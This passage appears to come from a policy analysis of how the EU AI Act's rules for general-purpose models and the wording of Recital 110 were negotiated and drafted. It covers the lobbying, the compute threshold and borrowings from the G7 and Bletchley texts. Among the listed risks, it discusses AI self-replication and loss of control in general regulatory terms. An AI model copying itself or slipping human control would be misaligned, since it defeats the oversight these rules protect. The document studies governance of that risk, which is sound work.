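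The non-paper discusses the risks of bias, abuse and a lack of information for companies further down the chain, but not loss of control. It does suggest, however, that the codes could follow principles from the G7's Hiroshima process, which also produced a code of conduct with wording close to Recital 110. The Council of the EU records a later compromise that kept codes as a way to comply with binding duties for models with systemic risk.

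### Risks in the model and risks in its use

The governments based their position on the claim that the inherent risks "lie in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". Companies had been making this argument for some time. *Byte by byte* (2023), by Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, quotes minutes of a March 2023 meeting at which Microsoft asked the Commission to concentrate on the risk of applications "and not on the technology". OpenAI had argued the same before it released ChatGPT.

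Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, made this argument by comparing his company's models to a programming language, which people can use to write ordinary software or malware. Sifted's *It is up to developers — not builders — to make AI safe* (2023) reports that he drew the comparison in early October. In a November statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he added that society bans malware but does not regulate the language C. He thought that nobody could regulate an "engine devoid of usage", and that nothing in the behaviour of foundation models justified changing the rules.

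This view has considerable merit, and it was also the reasoning behind the Commission's 2021 bill. A rule on recruitment software protects applicants whichever model the software uses. Legislators who regulate the model itself have to guess at thousands of uses and may burden many harmless ones.

But the comparison with C fails on the point most relevant to Recital 110, because a C program does what its author wrote, mistakes included, whereas a language model's behaviour comes from its training. Mensch also claimed both that the behaviour of existing models gave no cause for concern and that, as a general principle, only uses need rules. The first claim was an empirical judgement, and a defensible one for the small model that Mistral had just released, but it could become false as models improved. The general principle would then be no help, because the problem would be in the behaviour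 of the model itself.

Google's October paper has a similar difficulty. Google opposed a threshold based on user numbers because, it wrote, risk comes from "the a priori presence of harmful capabilities" and not from scale alone. A model has its capabilities before anyone builds an application on it. Google added that capability and risk differ, since a weak model in the wrong place can do more damage than a strong one. That is true, but it means both the model and its use matter, which is not what the three governments wrote.

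A defender of the governments could reply that every risk does arise from use in a broad sense, since a model can copy itself only if it is running and somebody has given it access to other computers. But the AI Act attaches most of its duties to particular uses, and the dangerous situation might not be among them. If a company lets a model write and test software on its servers, the rules for high-risk systems would probably not apply, because this is not recruitment, credit scoring or border control. Yet this kind of work gives a model the tools to copy itself. A developer's internal tests before release might also not be covered, because no customer has an application at that stage. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Microsoft had asked for an exemption for foundation models that were not on the market. This would have left such tests outside the rules.

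Kutterer reaches a similar conclusion from the law's structure. Systemic risks are by nature not restricted to one use, so in her view special duties for highly capable models widen the range of risks the Act covers without abandoning its risk-based approach. The three governments seem to have partly accepted this, since they wanted model cards to include results of bias studies and red-teaming. There would be little reason to run these tests on a model if all the risk came from its applications.

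Some critics of the non-paper made a different argument, about who can deal with a problem at the lowest cost. Bareis objected that the proposal would shift the costs of compliance and liability from the largest AI companies to thousands of smaller firms and public agencies that use their models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, likewise thought that regulating foundation model developers would simplify compliance for smaller companies. This argument works even if most harm occurs in applications, because it makes more sense for one developer to check a model for faults than for every customer to check it separately.

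### The lobbying against binding rules

The companies had much better access to the negotiators than their critics did. Corporate Europe Observatory, which openly opposes the lobbying, counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials in 2023 before publishing its count in November. Of these, 84 were with companies and trade associations, twelve with civil society and one with academics. Members of Parliament had registered 277 meetings on AI, two-thirds of them with industry. The counts come from official registers and don't show what anyone said or whether the meetings changed any votes.

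The lobbying papers are more informative about content. Google, Microsoft and Meta sent detailed amendments to national governments, and Corporate Europe Observatory obtained copies through requests to the Swedish government. Meta's 134-page document used the negotiators' four-column format, with its own suggestions in the last column. The companies did not simply side with the Council against Parliament. In its September recommendations, Microsoft (2023) criticised the Council for extending high-risk requirements to all sorts of general-purpose systems and welcomed Parliament's "more targeted approach". It then tried to soften that approach, partly by removing the references to independent experts. Google wanted rules only for the most capable foundation models, and only when they were deployed for high-risk uses.

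European companies probably had more influence on the events of November. Mistral was a few months old and had 22 employees, but it had hired Cédric O, a former French state secretary for digital affairs. Social Europe reports that he took charge of EU relations when the company opened a lobbying office in Brussels that summer. He helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned that Parliament's rules would bring disproportionate costs and liability. He also wrote that the provisions would effectively ban European language models. Yet in 2022, while in office, he had told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation".

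Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) describes a dinner President Macron hosted for representatives of Mistral and another French start-up, Dust. Dust's founder, Stanislas Polu, wrote afterwards that for the first time he had said something one week and seen the head of state make an announcement based on it the next. This is unusually direct evidence that French start-ups could influence the president, but it does not show that the announcement concerned foundation models.

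In Germany, Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries twelve times between June and November 2023, according to the same article. Its founder, Jonas Andrulis, attended the cabinet's retreat in August. In papers obtained by the German group LobbyControl, the company argued that the law should regulate applications, not models. The government took almost the same position in November. But Aleph Alpha had accepted tiers and outside testing for closed models in the European AI Forum's October statement, so it was either seeking looser rules in private or willing to accept stricter rules than its government wanted.

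The governments also had their own reasons. After an October meeting at which French, German and Italian officials discussed industrial cooperation on AI with companies, the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation". All three governments wanted a European competitor to the American companies, so their ministers might have opposed strict rules for models even without lobbying from Aleph Alpha.

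Larger trade groups then supported the non-paper. Kelly reports in *European AI startups risk being “regulated out of existence”* that DigitalEurope, which represents technology companies, welcomed it as a step towards limiting the rules for foundation models to transparency requirements. The group argued that the Act did not have to regulate every new technology.

### The campaign for binding rules

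Researchers, think tanks and civil-society groups responded with letters and proposals. Open Markets Institute's *Major researchers, think tanks, CSOs support Spanish foundation models risk management approach* describes a letter backing the presidency. The letter's supporters pointed to the G7 code of conduct, the new AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States, and the White House's executive order on AI, and argued that the EU was uniquely placed to add enforceable rules. A group of AI experts wrote to the German government on 28 November, warning that people would regard a weakened or failed Act as "a historic failure" if it left out foundation models.

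The supporters did not all want the same rules. The Mozilla Foundation, which promotes an open internet, called for a third way with tiers and proportionate duties, under which a small company or research group that released an advanced open-source model could ask to be excused from some duties. On 1 December, researchers at Stanford CRFM (2023), a university centre that studies foundation models, set out the positions of the institutions and main interest groups. They noted that Parliament considered requirements necessary, the Commission had proposed two tiers, and the Council was still divided.

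Organisations concerned with AI safety went further and asked for a separate tier for "frontier" models. RCG, an international science-policy group, proposed in its *Position Paper* to define a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model trained with more than a set amount of compute. Like Meta, RCG supplied paragraphs that negotiators could insert directly into the law. AI governance researchers were already discussing the idea. Kutterer cites a prominent July 2023 paper that gave 10^26 operations as an example of a threshold above which a model might have sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

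The presidency's scheme of 17 October has much in common with these proposals, including the use of compute to identify a small group of models for special treatment. It also referred to recent research on the subject, so it probably drew on the same work. The similarity is weaker evidence of a shared motive, because someone worried about disinformation, market power or cyberattacks could also want a compute threshold. The risks the presidency named were also much more conventional than self-replication.

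### What participants later said

The companies were fairly content with the outcome. Corporate Europe Observatory quotes Mensch telling Le Monde that the final Act was "perfectly manageable", and Andrulis saying that a lot of work had led to "significant improvements on the finish line". In March 2025 Mensch still thought the law had been premature and too focused on technology, but he told Bertuzzi (2025), a journalist who had followed the negotiations closely, that it was "in a workable state". These remarks fit the view that lobbying had softened the rules, but company heads might also say such things to reassure investors and customers about a law their companies now had to follow.

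Corporate Europe Observatory gives a secondhand account, from Bertuzzi, that many people involved in the negotiations had noticed lobbying by Microsoft, Google and other large companies fade towards the end, because Mistral had done the "dirty work" for them. The account seemed more plausible after February 2024, when Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral and a €15 million investment. Green members of Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Mistral had served as a front for Microsoft. Bertuzzi asked whether the deal was already being prepared during the talks, but neither the anonymous recollections nor the timing shows whether it was. The large companies may have lobbied less because they saw that three governments were now making their case.

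Corporate Europe Observatory considers the Franco-German-Italian front largely successful because many of the duties in Parliament's mandate disappeared. But the final Act has two tiers and binding rules for the models themselves, both of which the three governments had explicitly opposed.

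## Council records: how the systemic-risk tier was agreed

On 19 November 2023, days after France, Germany and Italy asked for self-regulation, the Commission circulated a compromise. It kept the tiers but applied them to "general-purpose AI" instead of foundation models, and it proposed codes of practice for models with systemic risk. Less than three weeks later, the negotiators reached a deal on much the same terms.

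The Council's papers cover most of what happened in between. They show the exact wording under discussion on a given day, but press reports are still the main source for who argued what.

### The Commission's compromise

*EU AI legislation Commission seeks to reinstate framework focusing on AI*, a short online summary of the proposal, mentions a distinction between models and the systems companies build on them. It also mentions transparency and risk-reduction duties for models with systemic risk.

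The new name, "general-purpose AI model", suited both institutions because it combined the Council's 2022 term, "general-purpose AI system", with Parliament's 2023 term, "foundation model". The word "model" mattered more, because it allowed duties to apply to a model before anyone built a product on it. The three governments had also asked for a distinction between models and systems, but their aim was to keep binding rules off the models.

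Under the compromise, the law itself would still set duties for models, as Parliament wanted, with stricter ones for the most capable. The three governments got a shorter list of duties and codes of practice that companies would help write. In October the presidency had wanted very capable models to undergo regular red-teaming by outsiders and checks by independent auditors. Nine days after the Commission's proposal, the presidency sent the ambassadors a draft that required neither, although the AI Office could still appoint outside experts to examine a particular model. Taylor Wessing judged that the compromise weakened regulation overall and expected Parliament to resist it.

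How much the governments had gained depended on whether a code would replace legal duties or only explain how to meet them. If it replaced them, a company could ignore the code with few consequences, but otherwise a company that ignored it would still have to meet the duties some other way.

The two sides still disagreed about this at a technical meeting on 27 November. Agence Europe's *AI Act, European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock* reports that Parliament's team would accept a code if the law also contained basic duties for all models and binding rules on cybersecurity, evaluation and testing for those with systemic risk. The presidency made clear that it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct. Its draft the next day did go beyond them, so it may have been unwilling to offer Parliament something the ambassadors had not yet authorised.

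### What the ambassadors were asked to accept

The presidency attached this draft to a note for Coreper, document 16097/23, which was the last part of a longer request. In a paper of 24 November, the presidency had listed twelve political topics for the final trilogue and put off six of them, including foundation models, to a second meeting of the ambassadors. It had consulted the governments between 9 and 23 November, in meetings and by questionnaire. The note and the paper are both on the Council's public website.

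According to the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2023), Coreper started preparing the revised mandate on 29 November and finished on 1 December. Document 16097/23 appears only under 1 December, so the ambassadors dealt with the model rules that day.

The presidency asked member states whether they could accept the draft rules for models and systems, let future codes cover the measurement of energy use, and exempt open-source models without systemic risk. It described the draft as containing "only very limited obligations", a sensible way to present it to governments that had wanted none.

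The duties were binding all the same. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to evaluate it by standard methods, document it, inform the companies building on it, respect copyright, summarise its training data and make its output detectable as artificial. A provider of a model with systemic risk would also have to:

- work with the Commission on codes of practice, "taking into account international approaches";
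- assess and reduce possible systemic risks at EU level;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks.

If a provider followed a Commission-approved code, the authorities would presume that it had met the duties the code covered. A provider that did not follow the code would have to show the Commission that it was complying by other adequate means. Providers would therefore have to meet the duties whether or not they followed a code, and Parliament's main condition was already in the Council's draft before the trilogue began.

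The Commission would have the sole power to enforce these rules, through the AI Office. It could demand documents, test a model and, if testing raised serious concern about a systemic risk, require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The presidency left the size of the fines blank.

The draft also defined systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that could seriously harm, among other things, "the society as a whole". This included risks to national security and public health. The presidency explained that the outputs of a model with these capabilities "may not be known and understood" when the developer releases it. This would cover a model that behaves in ways nobody intended, but the draft does not mention self-replication or human intent.

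The draft does use the word "alignment", in an annex on technical documentation. Providers would have to describe any changes they had made to a model, "including alignment and finetuning", with training with human feedback given as the example. Alignment here means a technique developers use, rather than a problem they might fail to solve. The phrase "international approaches", from the duty to work on codes, also appears in Recital 110, where it introduces the list of specific risks. The presidency had attached only a few recitals, mostly on the overlap with the EU's law on online platforms, and left placeholders for others, so the absence of self-replication from this draft is weak evidence about what the drafters had in mind by then.

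The official record of the 1 December discussion is a single sentence, which says that the committee "finished preparing a revised mandate" and names no speaker. Thirteen governments filed a joint statement on another law discussed that day, but no government filed one on the AI Act. This suggests that none wanted to protest formally, though some may have objected in the room.

Table.Media's *AI Act dispute over foundation models and GPAI before the trilogue* describes intense discussions among the ambassadors on a Friday afternoon, probably 1 December. France still wanted "regulated self-regulation", while other governments were somewhat more flexible. The presidency was confident it could bring France, Germany and Italy back behind the Council's mandate.

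### The final trilogue

The last trilogue began at 3 p.m. on Wednesday 6 December and ended shortly before midnight on Friday. Agence Europe counted more than 37 hours of talks. The negotiators settled the rules for models in the first session, which ended after 22 hours, at 1 p.m. on Thursday. They spent Friday mainly on banned practices, police use of facial recognition and national security.

Agence Europe thought that Parliament had prevailed on models and the Council on security, but there is no record that they traded one for the other. The Belgian presidency, which had taken over from Spain, summarised the deal for the ambassadors in a document dated 26 January 2024 and published by the Council. It described several exchanges of concessions on policing, none of which involved the model rules.

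There is also some doubt about how far Parliament prevailed on models. During the talks, Agence Europe's *After more than 32 hours of discussions, Europe’s co-legislators are pulling out* described the provisional agreement as close to the Commission's compromise. The table compares the draft the ambassadors received in November with the final deal.

| Point | Presidency's draft, 28 November 2023 | Final deal |
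|---|---|---|
| Training compute above which the law presumes high-impact capabilities | 10^26 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| Business users | 10,000 in the EU are enough to presume a significant market impact, a separate ground for the strict tier | A criterion the Commission considers when it places an individual model in the strict tier |
| Model evaluation | All models | Models with systemic risk |
| Adversarial testing | Describe it in the documentation, where applicable | Compulsory for models with systemic risk |
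| If the code is inadequate | Providers show other means of compliance | The Commission can also impose common rules |
| Changing the compute threshold | The Commission may do so | The Commission must do so as technology develops |

Both of Agence Europe's descriptions are accurate. The negotiators kept the structure of the November draft, which followed the Commission's compromise. They made the upper tier stricter and easier to enter, as Parliament wanted, and dropped the evaluation requirement for ordinary models. Parliament also won reporting on energy consumption, although press reports differ on whether this applied to all models or only to those with systemic risk.

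France, Germany and Italy got their codes of practice, but as a way to comply with the law rather than a replacement for it. The Next Web (2023) quotes the Commission describing the result as "additional binding obligations" that the codes would put into operation. SCL's *European Parliament and Council reach provisional agreement on AI Act* adds that providers could rely on the codes until harmonised standards, the technical specifications that European standards bodies write for EU laws, were available. The Commission's power to impose common rules meant that the industry could not weaken the duties by failing to produce an adequate code.

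The three governments got part of what they wanted on sanctions. They had asked for no sanctions at first, and the final deal ruled out fines for providers of general-purpose models in the first year the rules applied.

### The bargain over the threshold

The Belgian presidency's note of January 2024 is the clearest official account of the bargaining over compute. The presidency told the ambassadors that the initial threshold of 10^25 was "higher than what the EP initially wanted" but lower than the 10^26 in the Council's mandate. It did not give Parliament's figure, which may have been as low as 10^21, the bottom of the range that Kutterer reported, but she did not attribute 10^21 to anyone.

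Suppose a developer has 10,000 processors, each carrying out 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second. A training run would reach 10^25 operations after about 29 days, 3 × 10^25 after 87 days and 10^26 after 289 days.

If the developer stops training after 87 days, the model has used 3 × 10^25 FLOP, three times the agreed threshold. The law therefore presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities and places it in the systemic-risk tier. Under the Council's mandate, the same model would have reached only 30 per cent of the threshold, so its training compute alone would not have put it in the tier. Parliament's original threshold, which was below 10^25, would have covered it.

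The model could still have entered the Council's strict tier if its developer had made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, because the presidency's draft would then have presumed a significant impact on the market. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 therefore mattered most for capable models with few business customers, such as newly released ones. People outside the company also know least about how a model behaves just after its release.

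In the recitals of January 2024, the operations counted towards the threshold include those used for fine-tuning and for producing synthetic data (training material that other models generate), as well as the main training run. A developer that spent 9 × 10^24 operations on the main run and 2 × 10^24 on the other steps would exceed the threshold, with a total of 1.1 × 10^25. It would have to notify the AI Office within two weeks of exceeding the threshold or learning that it was going to. It could then argue that its model, because of its particular characteristics, did not present systemic risks.

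The negotiators expected the threshold to change, and the Commission had to adapt it to developments such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because developers can get the same capabilities from less compute. But more efficient hardware lets more developers reach the threshold, which is a reason to raise it if the tier is meant for the few most advanced models.

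The negotiators defined the tier by high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so the standard rises whenever a better model appears. This makes sense for keeping the number of regulated companies small, but less sense for self-replication, because a model that can copy itself does not lose that ability when a competitor releases something better. The Commission's power to place individual models in the tier could help with such cases, but only if someone first identified them.

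The governments also lost some influence over future changes to the threshold. In November the presidency wanted the Commission to update it through implementing acts, which a committee of member-state representatives votes on. By January the presidency had accepted that the law allowed only delegated acts for such updates. The Commission adopts these itself, and Parliament or the Council can object afterwards.

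None of this explains why the negotiators chose 10^25 and not, say, 3 × 10^25. In their remarks to the press when the talks ended, Benifei praised Parliament's resilience and Artigas called the agreement "a historical achievement", but neither discussed the threshold.

The Spanish presidency had accepted a figure ten times lower than the one in its mandate, which would normally require Coreper's permission. Yet the Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024) for 4 to 12 December lists no discussion of the AI Act. The presidency may have consulted the governments informally during the talks, or relied on the ambassadors to approve the whole package later.

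### The approval of 2 February 2024

In January officials brought the recitals into line with the articles. Bertuzzi (2024) reports that some governments tried informally to influence the preamble at this stage, but had little room to win concessions because the articles were already fixed. The text of 26 January includes recital 110, then numbered 60m, with the phrases on alignment and self-replication.

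The Belgian presidency presented the final text to the governments on 24 January, and most of them entered reservations because they had not had time to study it. The presidency gave them a choice between accepting and rejecting the text. France tried to delay the vote and to gather enough opponents to win concessions or block the deal.

Its chances largely disappeared on 30 January, when the German digital minister, Volker Wissing, who had been isolated within the governing coalition, announced that Germany would support the agreement. Italy held the presidency of the G7, where AI was a major topic, and preferred to avoid a public dispute. The French government was divided. The economy ministry was critical of the deal, but the culture ministry wanted to protect copyright holders and the interior ministry was pleased with the exceptions for the police.

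France then agreed, but accounts differ on what it received in return. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement* reports that France obtained regular updates of the threshold and the protection of business secrets in a recital. "The French position has become favourable because we have been heard," the economy ministry said. Open Future's *Compromise text approved by the Member States* (2024) reports that France backed down on its objections that the threshold was too low and the copyright provision too broad.

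The documents mostly support Open Future's account. On 2 February the ambassadors confirmed document 5662/24, the same text the presidency had sent them on 26 January, and it already contained both points that France was said to have obtained. The protection of business secrets was older still, since Open Future's *Final compromise language on GPAI systems and open source emerges* (2023) quotes similar wording from a compromise text leaked during the December trilogue. The threshold stayed at 10^25. France may have helped turn the Commission's option to update it into an obligation, but the Council papers do not show who asked for that change.

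The new element on 2 February was a declaration by the Commission. France summarised it three months later in a statement included in the Council of the EU's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024). According to France, the Commission had promised expert groups to help fit the Act together with other EU laws, and a template for training-data summaries that balanced business confidentiality with copyright. It had also promised to update the law as technology advanced, "in particular for the classification parameters" for general-purpose models. The declaration was a political commitment outside the text of the law, so it gave France reason to expect a review of the threshold but did not guarantee that the threshold would be raised.

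Bertuzzi reports that the ambassadors' vote was unanimous. The Council of the EU's *Summary Record* (2024) for that day contains no vote count and states only that the committee "analysed and confirmed agreement on the final compromise text". It lists statements by Austria, Slovakia and the Commission, but none by France.

The formal votes followed in Parliament on 13 March and in the Council on 21 May. France and Austria filed statements for the Council's vote. France wrote about innovation, confidentiality and the classification of models, and Austria mainly about data protection and police use of AI. Neither government mentioned self-replication or the control of advanced models.

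## Comparing the texts: where the wording of Recital 110 came from

The list of risks in Recital 110 comes almost entirely from two international documents that governments published in autumn 2023. The phrase on control and alignment matches the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November. The other seven items, including self-replication, match a G7 code of conduct of 30 October, and several of them go back to commitments that AI companies made at the White House in July. The drafters had compiled the list by the first night of the final trilogue, 6 to 7 December.

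### The three earlier documents

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* contains eight voluntary commitments that several AI companies made on 21 July 2023, five weeks after Parliament adopted its mandate. They applied only to generative models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and the other leading models of the time. In the first, the companies promised to have their own staff and independent experts red-team every major new model, and to give "significant attention" to five kinds of risk. The fourth was the capacity of models to copy themselves. The US government also promised to work with its allies on "a strong international code of conduct" for AI.

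The G7, a group of seven large democracies whose meetings the EU also takes part in, published such a code on 30 October. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* is also voluntary. The G7 governments called on developers to follow it while the governments worked on more lasting rules. Its section on testing lists seven kinds of risk to which developers "commit to devote attention".

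Two days later, 28 countries and the EU issued *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) at the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The declaration is a diplomatic statement and has no list of risks for developers to test. One paragraph concerns "frontier" AI, meaning the most capable models. Fortune (2023) called the declaration a good snapshot of what the signatories understood about AI at the time and highlighted the phrase "alignment with human intent".

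The table sets the eight items of the recital, in the European Commission's online text of the Act, beside the three documents.

| Recital 110 | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Misuse only, as an area for red-teaming | No such item | Same words |
| "chemical, biological, radiological, and nuclear risks" | "Bio, chemical, and radiological risks" | Same words | "biotechnology", as a special concern |
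| "offensive cyber capabilities" | "Cyber capabilities" | Same words | "cybersecurity", as a special concern |
| "control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure" | "control physical systems" | Same words | No such item |
| "making copies of themselves or 'self-replicating' or training other models" | "make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'" | Same words | No such item |
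| "harmful bias and discrimination" | "bias and discrimination" | Same words | Bias mitigation, as a general aim |
| "the facilitation of disinformation or harming privacy" | Privacy, in a separate commitment on research | Same words | "disinformation", as a risk that frontier AI may amplify |
| "a chain reaction with considerable negative effects" | No such item | Same words | No such item |

### Control and alignment

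The first item of the recital shares fifteen consecutive words with the Bletchley Declaration: "from potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human ...". The wording is also unusual. Researchers usually write about the alignment problem or about loss of control, and "issues of control relating to alignment" looks like a diplomat's compromise between the two. Two groups of drafters are very unlikely to have arrived at it separately, so the EU's drafters must have copied it from the declaration, or perhaps from a draft that governments exchanged before the summit.

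This explains why the recital, oddly, puts deliberate misuse and unintended control problems into a single item. In the declaration, the signatories named two general causes of harm from frontier AI and then the areas that worried them most. In the recital, the two causes became one item in a list of otherwise more specific dangers, so the items overlap. For example, someone who uses a model to design a nerve agent falls under both the first item and the second.

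The drafters took only part of the passage. The declaration's signatories went on to say that the capabilities of these models "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict", and they warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". Recital 110 contains neither statement, and the largest harm for which it gives a size is one that affects "up to an entire city".

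The drafters already knew the argument about poorly understood capabilities from the Spanish presidency's papers of October and November, but the definition that contained it was gone by 6 December. A milder version appears in the January 2024 text, in the recital after the risk list, where the drafters wrote that people may understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release.

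### Self-replication

The self-replication item in Recital 110 comes from the Hiroshima AI Process code. The EU's drafters copied the whole item, including the quotation marks around "self-replicating". The Bletchley Declaration does not mention self-replication. None of the three earlier documents contains both this item and the phrase about alignment and control, so the two came from different sources.

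The G7 governments had in turn worked from the White House list. Both documents include the same 21-word caveat about the defensive uses of cyber capabilities, and their first four items are in the same order. The United States, a G7 member, had announced in July that it wanted an international code, so it probably brought the list to the talks.

The G7 expanded the list to include nuclear risks, interference with critical infrastructure, threats to democratic values and the chain reaction. It also changed "cyber capabilities" to "offensive cyber capabilities" and revised the item on self-replication in two ways.

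The first change replaced "capacity" with "risks". Testers can measure fairly directly a model's capacity to copy itself, by giving it access to a second computer and checking whether a working copy appears there. The risk also depends on whether the model would copy itself without being told to, and whether anyone would notice and stop it.

The second change, the addition of "training other models", is harder to interpret. Read literally, the phrase covers a lot of normal engineering, because developers routinely use one model to train another, for example by having it write training data or grade answers. The Council of the European Union's January 2024 text even counts the production of such data towards the compute threshold. The G7 presumably meant a model that trains another without permission or supervision, but neither it nor the EU's drafters said so.

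The worry about self-replication is older than the White House list. Kutterer calls it a hypothetical risk and cites OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4. She notes that the documents OpenAI released with that model also covered weapons, cybersecurity and interaction with other systems. All of these subjects were on the White House list four months later. The companies' risk assessments may therefore have been a source for the list, although she describes an overlap in subjects, not in wording.

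### How the drafters adapted the G7 list

The EU's drafters copied the weapons item in Recital 110 from the G7 code, not from the original White House list. The White House item covers "weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 code omits the comma after "design", which leaves the meaningless phrase "design acquisition", and Recital 110 has the same error. A shared mistake is better evidence of copying than a shared idea, because two writers seldom make the same mistake independently.

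The longest match is the last item, on the chain reaction, with 31 words in common, including "an entire domain activity", which is not normal English. The item does not mention AI, so taken literally it covers any event that sets off a chain reaction in a city, such as a fire at an electricity substation. The item is in neither of the other two documents, and the G7 governments did not explain in the code what they meant by it.

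The G7 code is about "advanced AI systems", but the EU's new rules were about models, so the drafters removed the word "systems" or "system" from four items. In one of them, they carelessly dropped the word "which" as well. The G7's phrase "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery" became "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled" in the recital, and the error is still in the law.

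They also made three cuts:

- **Weapons.** The G7 had mentioned "non-state actors", such as terrorist groups, as people for whom AI might make weapons easier to obtain.
- **Cyber capabilities.** The White House and the G7 had both acknowledged that these could be useful for defence. A model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them.
- **Bias.** The G7 had added violations of existing law, including on privacy and data protection. The EU already had such laws, so the drafters may have thought this unnecessary.

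Only the second cut changes the meaning much. With the caveat, a reader could see that the same capability might be a reason to build a model as well as to worry about it, but the recital gives only the reason to worry.

The purpose of the list also changed. The White House and the G7 had written it to guide developers on what to test for. In the recital, it illustrates what the EU means by systemic risk.

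Kutterer gives the Hiroshima code as an example of what "international approaches" means in the Act's article on codes of practice, and the recital's use of the expression probably refers to the code too. The oldest known version of the recital reads "international approaches such have so far identified". The stray "such" could be left over from "such as" and a list of documents that somebody deleted, or it could be a typing error. In the same version, the drafters wrote of a need to "devote attention" to these risks, which is the G7's expression.

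### High-impact capabilities and frontier AI

The Bletchley Declaration probably also influenced the article of the Act that defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in" the most advanced general-purpose models. The Bletchley signatories had described frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models".

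The text shares only five consecutive words with the Bletchley Declaration, which could be a coincidence, but the timing makes borrowing more likely. In its paper of 17 October, the Spanish presidency still described the upper tier as models that go beyond the state of the art. By 28 November, the Council of the European Union's draft for the ambassadors used the standard "match or exceed". The declaration, which Spain signed, came out between these two dates.

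The declaration also uses "general-purpose AI models, including foundation models". Eighteen days later, the Commission proposed replacing the term "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models". But both terms were already widely used in Brussels, so this overlap is much weaker evidence.

The new standard also covers models that only equal the best one already on the market. Suppose two companies release equally capable models a month apart, and no other model is as capable. Only the first goes beyond the state of the art. The White House commitments would also have covered only the first, since they applied only to models "more powerful than any currently released models". Under the wording the EU adopted, both models have high-impact capabilities.

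### Dating the paragraph

The earliest known text with the paragraph is a leaked draft, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023). According to its file name, it is version 4, dated 6 December 2023. The paragraph is on the second page, under the heading "Clarifying recital – systemic risk", and includes all eight items.

Other sources support the date in the file name, which is weak evidence on its own. Reuters reported on 7 December, during the talks, that it had seen a leaked compromise proposal (*EU's AI Act could exclude open-source models from regulation*, 2023). Kutterer, working from a text that the Spanish presidency distributed that day and Contexte leaked, describes the same recital, including the potential for models "to replicate or train other models". Open Future's *A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), published on 14 December, quotes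 a clause on open-source models that is nearly identical to the one in the leaked draft. The paragraph therefore existed by the time the negotiators settled the rules for models, around midday on 7 December.

It is harder to say when the drafters first wrote the paragraph, but it was probably not before the Bletchley Declaration of 1 November. The presidency's draft of 28 November does not contain it, but that draft was still missing most of its recitals, so the paragraph could already have existed in someone else's papers.

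The drafters probably wrote the paragraph, at least in its present form, together with the new definition of systemic risk, in the eight days between 28 November and 6 December. The paragraph's first sentence refers three times to effects or consequences of AI models, twice with the words "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". Those words are also in the December draft's definition of systemic risk, whereas the November definition referred to a "serious negative impact on products, capital and services". The drafters could also have written the paragraph first and then changed the definition to fit, but this would have been unusual.

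The phrase has a closer source in EU law than in the Bletchley or Hiroshima documents. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, mentions "actual or foreseeable negative effects on democratic processes" and requires the largest platforms to assess systemic risks. The presidency had included a recital on that law in November. Recital 110 thus opens with the EU's own language about platforms and does not draw on international documents until its third sentence.

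### The revision of January 2024

The December draft shows that officials did not add the list of risks after the political deal. The Belgian presidency wrote in its note of 26 January 2024 that Parliament and the Council had done further technical work that month to align the recitals with the articles. Officials made only slight changes to the paragraph in January and again before publication.

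| Passage | Draft of 6 December 2023 | Text of 26 January 2024 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | "illegal, false, discriminatory, or otherwise harmful" | "illegal, false, or discriminatory" | As in January |
| Autonomy of the model | "degree" | "degree" | "level" |
| Start of the list | "international approaches such have" | "international approaches have" | As in January |
| Attention to the risks | "devote" | "devote" | "pay" |
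| The eight items | Complete | No change | New style of quotation marks only |

The only substantive change was to delete "or otherwise harmful", a vague category that could have covered almost any unpleasant content. Changing "devote" to "pay" removed one of the traces of the G7 code. The lawyer-linguists, who check the wording of EU laws before publication, probably made that change. Nobody restored the missing "which" or comma at either stage.

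The text leaked before the presidency published its note. According to Sidley's *Unofficial Final Text of EU AI Act Released* (2024), member states' representatives reportedly received it on 21 January, and it was online the next day. IAPP's *EU AI Act draft consolidated text leaked online* describes two versions, an 892-page four-column table from Bertuzzi and a 258-page consolidated text from Laura Caroli, an adviser in Parliament. Both came too late to show when the paragraph was written, since it was already in the December draft. The table also doesn't help much in identifying who wrote it, because wording that first arose in the talks isn't attributed to any institution.

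The presidency's description understated the January work in one respect. The text of 26 January adds several recitals on models to the December draft, and the one on cybersecurity, numbered 60r, also draws on the G7 code. Both the recital and the code mention protecting "algorithms, servers, and datasets, such as through operational security measures for information security" and call for measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks involved".

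Officials had therefore either gone back to the code in January or prepared these recitals earlier in a separate paper. Either way, they drew on the code for routine matters such as access controls as well as for self-replication.

### Who proposed the paragraph, and why

Kutterer writes that the Commission guided the deal and that the Spanish presidency's proposals also shaped it, but she does not say who drafted the recital. Open Future analysed the compromise text, also without saying who wrote it.

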